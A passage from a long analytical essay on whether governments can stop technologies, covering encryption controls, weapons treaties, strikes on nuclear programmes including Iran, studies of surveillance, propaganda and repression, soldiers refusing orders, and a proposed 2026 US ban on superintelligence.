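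The pause had lasted seven months. Scientists, not governments, organised Asilomar, and they never meant to stop the technology, though people often cite the meeting as proof that a technology can be stopped. The organisers also had unusual advantages, since few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories relied on public funding, and nobody was yet making money from the technique. That changed quickly, and by 1978 researchers had made human insulin with altered bacteria.

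The United States tried to restrict encryption when it was already useful and easy to copy. For most of the 1990s, it treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited most exported software to 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying combinations on about 250 ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to break this way. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

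US export controls failed to keep strong encryption software in the country. Philip Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. American companies complained that the controls lost them sales without stopping the spread of encryption, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

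The American government tried to pervert encryption as well as block it. Its intelligence agencies wanted foreigners to use encryption weak enough for the agencies to read. At home, the White House proposed the Clipper chip in 1993, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Vinge's imaginary Secure Hardware Environment is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Hardly anyone bought the chip because customers had better alternatives, so both attempts failed for similar reasons. The export rules did some lasting harm, though. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

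### Biological and chemical weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibited states from developing, making or storing such weapons but provided no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Its scientists used gene splicing to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the dangers that had worried Berg. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.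 Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

For nearly two decades, the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention with almost no risk that anyone could prove it. Inspection was so poor that the detection rate, in the earlier game between two states, would be close to zero, and neither side could show the other that it was complying. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, many of those involved believed that the Americans were cheating too.

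The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and its members have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they declared. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but evidently not everything, because inspectors concluded that its air force used sarin again in 2017. Even so, chemical weapons have nearly disappeared from the arsenals of major powers, partly because troops with masks and protective suits can survive them, so armies lose little by giving them up.

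### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether states can stop a technology, because owning them brings great advantages. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all others. No state could use its veto to escape punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

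The Soviet Union instead wanted all bombs destroyed before controls began. Baruch's plan would have made it open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have made the United States disarm before it could check anything. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The most serious attempt to block nuclear weapons altogether thus failed even though only one country had them at the time, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

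Governments later tried to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. As of 2026, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gets some of the credit. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspection. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure each country's nuclear material and check whether any is missing. They treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly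 enough for one bomb. Nuclear material is a good thing to inspect because producing the uranium for a crude bomb takes an industrial plant with thousands of centrifuges and is much harder than designing the bomb.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Sweden had largely abandoned its weapons research before 1970. American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and many other countries relied on an ally's nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea did, and inspectors found discrepancies in its accounts in the early 1990s, but the penalty failed to stop it from leaving in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later.

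The treaty also did not stop its recognised nuclear powers from improving their arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) describes a decade in which the world's arsenals grew and improved, especially China's.

### Raids on reactors

Some governments have used military force rather than treaties to stop a technology. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states that had no nuclear weapons. The first target was a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactors. A British commando raid failed in 1942, a bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry that was taking heavy water to Germany. Germany never came close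 to building a bomb, but its army had largely lost interest in one by 1942, so the Allies may have been attacking a project that was already failing.

The most debated case is Osirak, a research reactor that France supplied to Iraq and IAEA inspectors monitored. Iranian jets damaged it slightly in 1980. Israeli jets destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs.

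Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor outside inspection, and had not meant to make plutonium for bombs there.

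Israel therefore destroyed a reactor that brought Iraq closer to a bomb, though less directly than Begin believed, and gave Iraq a stronger reason to want one. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the attack. It was at war with Iran and might have started a weapons programme anyway, with a working reactor to learn from.

War and inspections ended Iraq's nuclear programme. During the 1991 Gulf War, many American bombs missed Iraqi nuclear plants, and some sites survived because the United States didn't know about them. UN inspectors found and dismantled the hidden programme after Iraq's defeat. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted it.

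Israel's raid on Syria in September 2007 looks like a clearer success. It destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the ruins, few leaders condemned the attack, and no evidence has emerged that Syria tried again. But the programme depended on one building and a foreign supplier, and from 2011 the government was fighting a civil war.

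These differences fit a hypothesis in Braut-Hegghammer's brief. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to start over after a raid. A country halfway to making its own bomb fuel might either give up or rebuild, since rebuilding is expensive but the raid has given it a reason to want a deterrent. If a country can already make bomb fuel but hasn't decided to build a bomb, an attack may push it to build one.

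### What the statistics show

Only a few studies have gone beyond single cases. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear programme. Their statistical analysis found that this was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were opposed. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the calculations but not the choice of cases.

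Fuhrmann and Kreps's most surprising finding was that neither the prospect of retaliation nor that of international condemnation deterred attackers. Yet Fuhrmann's own case histories contain several examples of such deterrence. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military toll, and India decided against attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. Perhaps such fears prevent some attacks, but the set of cases is too small for the effect to show up as a general pattern.

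In their second study, they examined whether attacks work, using 16 cases between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused delays came long before the target was close to having a nuclear weapon, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify legally.

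There is very little evidence for the better result. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that there had been only two peacetime strikes by then, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Even if both count as successes, two out of two is consistent with a true success rate as low as 16%.

Attackers also choose their targets. Fuhrmann lists programmes that other states seriously considered attacking and then left alone, and their later history is striking:

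| Programme | Who considered an attack | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China | United States, early 1960s | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | Built an arsenal it has never acknowledged |
| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | Built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| Pakistan | India, 1982 to 1987 | Tested bombs in 1998 |
| North Korea | United States, 1994 | Tested a bomb in 2006 |

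All five countries built the bomb, while none of the four whose programmes were actually attacked in those years (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria) did. This is weak evidence that bombing works, because attackers tend to spare the programmes that are hardest to destroy and the countries best able to hit back, which are also the most likely to succeed. Germany and Iraq also went on to lose wars, which would have ended their programmes anyway.

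### Sabotage and war in Iran

Other states have tried nearly every method of stopping Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and usually attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the controllers of centrifuges at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months and later installed many more.

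A 2015 agreement with Iran achieved more for a while. Iran accepted intrusive inspections and agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67%. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021.

In a 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than news reports implied, because neither the United States nor Israel had a history of open war with it. Iran and Israel began firing missiles at each other in 2024. On 13 June 2025 Israel started a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

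According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, American intelligence agencies estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need. The estimates count from whenever Iran decides to build a bomb, so they don't predict when it would have one.

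The estimate had not changed by May 2026, despite two months of a second war that the United States and Israel had begun on 28 February. They aimed mostly at Iran's conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily reach. The main remaining target is Iran's enriched uranium, but former American intelligence analyst Eric Brewer thinks most of it is probably too deep underground for American bombs. Before the first strikes Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Enriching it to the 90% that weapons designers prefer would take only about 1% of the work of reaching 90% from natural uranium.

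Nobody outside Iran can confirm this, because the strikes also ended most inspections. Just before the second war, the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the IAEA could not give the size or location of the stockpile, which inspectors should normally check every month. Iran had written that ordinary safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by November the agency still did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant. Iran had declared the plant the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit it the day the bombing started.

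Recent evidence from Iran is more favourable to the use of force. Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, as telling the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged sites. Fuhrmann and Kreps had expected Iran to be able to rebuild quickly, but so far it apparently hasn't tried, perhaps because it expects more bombs. *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026) reports that President Trump said on 26 November that the United States would hit Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground site near Natanz, if strikes resumed. He added that "we haven't seen any real activity there". Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) describes a Pentagon agency hurrying to test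 weapons that might penetrate deeper than the bombs used in 2025.

Israel also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that bombing can't destroy knowledge but "know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings make it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The intelligence estimate of the delay is too short if he is right, but too long if Iran has a hidden plant and still has its uranium.

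The attacks don't seem to have persuaded Iran to give up. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American analysts judged in July that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that in mid-November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still asking Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and accused it of "stonewalling". After two wars, Iran has no known bomb or working enrichment plant, and its enemies know less about its programme than they did before.

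### What the stopped technologies share

States have had most success restricting technologies that, like nuclear weapons, need rare materials, have few producers and earn little civilian profit. Encryption had none of these features, and American controls on it failed within a decade. AI already earns large civilian profits, as encryption did, although its most advanced forms depend on scarce chips.

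Biological weapons don't fit the pattern, because a state can grow anthrax with ordinary laboratory equipment. Most governments seem to have given them up because they are unpredictable, disgust people and offer little that other weapons don't. Governments would have no such reasons to give up a technology that promises a decisive advantage.

Nuclear power complicates the point about profit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that the United States essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry with onerous regulations. If so, the government held back a profitable civilian use of nuclear technology while keeping thousands of warheads. That precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes the power to stop a technology will protect the public from the state, because governments restrain companies much more easily than they restrain themselves.

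All these comparisons suffer from a selection problem, because technologies that governments stop early leave few traces. A 1995 international protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely, and few people remember it. Suppose governments tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 50. If historians noticed 45 of the failures but only 10 of the successes, the success rate would appear to be 18% instead of 50%.

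Secrecy can bias the record the other way, by making a failed ban look successful. A historian writing in 1985 would probably have counted the ban on biological weapons as a success, even though the Soviet program Biopreparat was secretly growing smallpox at the time.

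## Historical and statistical studies of technology and repression

Whether a technology helps rulers is easier to measure than whether governments can stop it, because a technology seldom reaches every part of a country at once, so researchers can compare places that had it with places that didn't. But governments don't choose the places at random. A police chief who expects riots buys cameras first, so cities with cameras may have more riots than cities without them, even if the cameras work. The best studies avoid this bias by using an accident, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal, that affected who was exposed to the technology and had little else to do with politics.

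### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) tested this claim in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*. German radio suits the test because its content changed twice. Until 1929 the stations carried almost no politics. The government then added news that favoured itself and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. Adena and colleagues used the position and power of the transmitters to predict reception in each locality, then compared how places with and without reception voted as the content changed.

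"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, rather than the 18.2% they received. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. Radio hurt the Nazis while their opponents controlled it and began to help them only after Hitler became chancellor, so it helped him consolidate power rather than get into office.

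The estimate for 1933 is the less reliable of the two. By then the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. If this terror was worse in towns with good radio reception, the estimated effect of radio would include some of the effect of the terror.

Germany soon had no real elections left to study, so Adena and colleagues turned to antisemitic letters in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and to deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio increased both overall, but it reduced both in places with a sizeable Jewish community and little history of antisemitism, judged by evidence going back as far as the massacres of Jews during the Black Death. Propaganda apparently put off listeners who already disagreed with it.

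During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority used the radio station RTLM to call for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked the signal to some villages. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares the number of people later prosecuted for violence in villages with and without reception. It attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10% of the total. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

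RTLM had more influence on organised killers than on other civilians. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of 6,000 militia members to reception in their own villages and that of another 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages, presumably because people there passed the message on. These 22,000 make up 29% of the 77,000 people prosecuted for militia violence. By the same estimates, RTLM accounts for about 29,000 of the 432,000 other perpetrators, or 7%.

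Gordon Danning disputes the estimate in an article he introduces in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech group. He objects that people who could receive a station didn't necessarily listen to it. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high. If the reception map were simply a noisy measure of who listened, the true effect would probably be larger. The estimate would be too high if villages with good reception were more violent for some other reason, such as easier access for the militias. The political scientist Scott Straus, quoted in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, thinks the broadcasts mattered only within "a broader context of violence". Comparing villages can't test that, because the whole country was going through a war and a coup.

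### Informers and their digital replacements

The Stasi's informers did damage that outlasted the East German state. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures this damage by comparing people who lived on either side of district borders. Berlin decided nearly everything in East Germany, but each district's Stasi office ran its own network of informers, so the density of spies could change sharply at a district border.

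In East German counties where the density of informers had been one standard deviation higher (more than a third of the average), people trusted strangers less after reunification, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They also earned €84 a month less, and the share of their time spent unemployed was 1.4 percentage points higher. The comparison's weak point is migration: if the most enterprising people were quickest to leave heavily watched counties once the Wall fell, lower incomes there might partly reflect who stayed. The comparison also can't show whether informers made the regime safer, because the regime fell everywhere at once.

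Digital surveillance may help rulers keep control with less of this damage, since people don't have to wonder which neighbours are informing on them. The political scientist Xu Xu compared digital and in-person surveillance in an experiment described in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). Both deterred people from taking part in politics, but digital surveillance felt less intrusive, and Xu expects that it can spread without much resistance.

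People's acceptance of surveillance has limits. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two online survey experiments with more than 2,000 Chinese respondents. They told everyone about the benefits of digital surveillance, and told some about its use for political control as well. Respondents weighed risks against benefits for each measure, and could accept one but reject another once the risks became more salient. The obvious weakness is that respondents who think the state may be watching have a reason to say they don't mind surveillance.

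Chen and Zhan argue in a later study, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of punishment. Whether this is reassuring depends on why the effect fades. If people relax because they notice that most breaches go unpunished, a system that followed up every breach would prevent this.

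### China's databases and cameras

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020), citizens hide their opinions, so a dictator can't pick out the few who would organise a protest. Instead, he spends money on welfare and public services to keep the moderate majority from joining them. Once surveillance identifies the organisers, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that the Chinese government built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop him. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Security spending then rose faster in the early group, by 3.6% to 11.6% depending on the statistical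 method.

The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu matched the counties with a database of political prisoners. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more prisoners a year than the others, a large increase given that the average county detained only 0.13. In absolute terms, that would come to about 60 more recorded prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, though the database certainly misses many.

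Welfare spending rose everywhere, but it rose by about 31 million yuan less in counties with the early databases than in other counties. The counties with databases also increased spending on agriculture by 10 million less and spending on security by 29 million more. The extra security spending could therefore account for only part of the shortfall in welfare and agriculture. Vinge expected rulers to keep their subjects content because they need them, but if Xu is right, a ruler who knows his subjects well enough needs to satisfy fewer of them.

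His evidence on spending is weaker than his evidence on arrests. He identifies the early prefectures by the awards their police won for finishing on time, so he may be comparing diligent police forces with lax ones. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first stage. He uses harvests as a sign of government support for farming, and finds that the counties with cameras produced 12% less cotton than expected. Street cameras seem unlikely to have caused that, and the pilot counties may have been turning into cities faster.

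The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already caught most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but his data can't distinguish between these explanations.

A government that has a list of its opponents can punish them with much simpler tools. In 2004 several million Venezuelans signed a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez, and his government distributed their names to officials in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, who found that the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment by 1.3 percentage points.

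### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that AI helps an autocrat. It uses 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, along with facial recognition purchases identified among some three million government contracts. One police contract in Heilongjiang province was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

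Police in China bought more facial recognition software after local unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, Beraja and colleagues looked at the weather. When people were protesting elsewhere in the country, local conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped determine whether a city joined in, but gave police no other reason to buy the software. Unrest that depended on the weather had an even larger effect on purchases.

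They then tested whether the software reduced unrest. In cities whose police already had one standard deviation more of it, weather that favoured protest increased unrest by about a quarter less. If the police had also bought more cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which supports Stross's point that surveillance was useless until a person or machine could go through the recordings. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no difference either.

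This evidence is good but not very precise. The margin of error on the simplest estimate runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The weather varies by chance, but cities choose how much facial recognition to buy, and a city that buys a lot may also be good at preventing protests in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations, including police hiring and the ambitions of local politicians, and found no support for them. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

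Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Soldiers and police who might refuse an order are one of the main limits on tyranny, so this small change in staffing may be the study's most important result.

The suppliers also benefited. Within two years of a first police contract in a city with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have (a 49% increase), some of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, spending on repression funded innovation, whereas Caplan expected closed societies to fall behind because they are bad at inventing things. However, most of the products were improvements on existing technology rather than breakthroughs, and China's AI companies were not working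 in isolation from the rest of the world.

Some of those exports went to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, particularly from China and particularly after unrest at home. An earlier version by Beraja and colleagues found no similar pattern in imports of AI from the United States or of other advanced technology from China. The surveillance AI imports coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. That doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government planning a crackdown has good reason to buy surveillance technology beforehand.

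### When technology helped the opposition

There is also good evidence that technology can weaken rulers. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian social network VK in a 2020 article in *Econometrica*. VK's founder was a student in St Petersburg, and the network caught on early in cities that happened to have sent students to his university while he was there. During the 2011 protests against electoral fraud, a 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the number of protesters there by about 19%. VK helped people who were already angry to find one another, but it did not turn its users against the government, and if anything made them more favourable to it.

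In a 2021 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the spread of mobile internet in 116 countries. As 3G coverage grew, people's approval of their governments fell, but only where the internet was uncensored.

Censorship can work without being very thorough. Between 2015 and 2017, Chen and Yang studied 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free tools for getting around China's internet controls (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). Access alone had almost no effect, because most of the students didn't use it to read political news. Chen and Yang also paid some of them $2.50 a time to answer quizzes based on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. The payments stopped after four months, but these students kept reading. On average they became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic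 about the economy, and the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile on Chen and Yang's questions. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves.

The students passed little of what they learned on to others, and Chen and Yang calculate that the censorship system could survive even if many more people had access. They studied students at an elite university in the capital, so other people might react differently. They also measured opinions and intentions, which may not lead to an uprising. Still, the result suggests that a censor can rely largely on people's lack of curiosity. An AI assistant that offered uncensored news unprompted might have the same effect as the quizzes, while a state-approved one could ensure that nobody felt the need to look for it.

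Hopes for technology were highest in 2011, when social media helped to bring down four of the world's longest-ruling dictators, in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen, according to Diendan's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a repost of an article by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. Other governments then learned to use the same technology. The three political scientists found that of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average. This is one of the few comparisons based on whether regimes last, but it is also one of the least conclusive, because a rich and well-organised dictatorship is likely both to survive and to have good software.

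Feldstein points out in *How Dictators Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders Choices* that a ruler who shuts down the internet to stop a protest also shuts down businesses. Targeted surveillance is attractive partly because it avoids this disruption.

### A general who said no

Social media brought crowds out in both Egypt and Syria, but most of the Syrian army's commanders stayed loyal and ordered their troops to fire on the protesters. Crowds can seldom overthrow a government whose soldiers are willing to keep shooting at them.

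On 18 May 1989 the Chinese army summoned Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army near Beijing, from hospital. His superiors told him to send 15,000 armed men with armoured vehicles into the capital to impose martial law on the protesters around Tiananmen Square. He refused to lead them. A six-hour video of his secret court-martial in March 1990, in which he explained his refusal, appeared online in November 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

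In the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), the general says he first asked which weapons the order covered and learned that they included heavy machine guns. He told his superiors that this was a mass political movement and that they should deal with it mainly by political means. If they had to use force, he said, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs. He argued that the lines are clear in a battle, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He admitted saying that such a task might make a man a sinner of history. He also told his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

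The court sentenced the general to five years in prison for refusing to carry out the order. The prosecutor complained that leaflets in the square had called him a hero of democracy. But he had never tried to stop his army from going to Beijing. By his own account, he thought that the unit should carry out the order but that he personally would not, and he passed it on by telephone before returning to hospital. His army went under other officers and was among the units that opened fire on the night of 3 June. The army could proceed despite a single refusal, even by a general.

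### When soldiers refuse to fire

Refusals to use force matter when they spread. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, local officials let some 70,000 people march past armed police and soldiers who had expected to stop them. The East German government fell within weeks. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed.

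In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute this partly to soldiers being more likely to change sides when the crowd is large, peaceful and full of people like themselves. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since soldiers also desert governments that are already losing.

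In a 2012 article on the Arab uprisings in *Comparative Politics*, Eva Bellin emphasised how armies are organised. Tunisia's army had its own career structure and could expect to outlive the president, so it had little to gain by shooting people for him. Syria's ruling family had filled the senior ranks with members of its own Alawite minority, who expected to lose everything if it fell. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited Sunnis from abroad to police its Shia majority. Syria's and Bahrain's rulers both wanted enforcers who had no ties to the protesters and no future under another government, and machines would meet both requirements.

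Replacing even some soldiers with machines could help prevent a mutiny. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of riots that works just as well for mutinies. Suppose that in an army of 100 soldiers, one will refuse to fire whatever the others do, a second will refuse if one other does, a third if two others do, and so on. The first refusal sets off the second, and eventually all 100 refuse. Now replace the second soldier with a machine that always obeys. The first soldier still refuses, but the third won't refuse until two others have, so he and the remaining 97 fire. Real soldiers' willingness to refuse isn't so evenly spread, but the example shows why a ruler might not need a fully automated army to be safe from his own troops.

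### From old tools to more capable ones

All of these studies examined governments whose enforcers were human. German radio depended on listeners who were ready to denounce their neighbours, RTLM on people willing to kill, and China's facial recognition on police to make the arrests. The results show how much a tool helps people who have already agreed to take part, but give little idea of what would happen if a government no longer needed their cooperation.

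The estimate also can't be reliably extrapolated to much higher levels of facial recognition, because the data contain few cities with that much. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the extra unrest in good protesting weather by a quarter, so a linear extrapolation implies that four standard deviations would eliminate it. The true effect might level off as the remaining protesters learn to cover their faces, or grow if the software becomes good enough to identify organisers before they arrange a protest.

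Nearly all the comparisons are also between places under the same ruler, which makes them credible but limits what they can show about whether he stays in power. If facial recognition just moved protests from one city to another, it would look effective in the city that bought it without helping the government as a whole. But if every city had it, protesters would have nowhere to start.

Most of the data on China are also out of date because they predate capable language models. The facial recognition systems that police bought between 2013 and 2019 could match a face to a name, but they couldn't interpret a person's messages, predict whom he would call next, or persuade him not to attend a protest.

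## Attempts since 2022 to slow or stop advanced AI

The most ambitious attempt to block a singularity by law is an American bill that neither house of Congress has voted on. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The actions governments have taken against AI since 2022 are much milder, except for one drone attack that had another purpose.

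### What the bill would ban

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a threshold the department's head would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that wasn't already on the market.

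If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and in practice runs at 40% of that, a training run of 10^25 operations would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 29 days. Few universities could afford this, but the leading AI companies run much larger projects.

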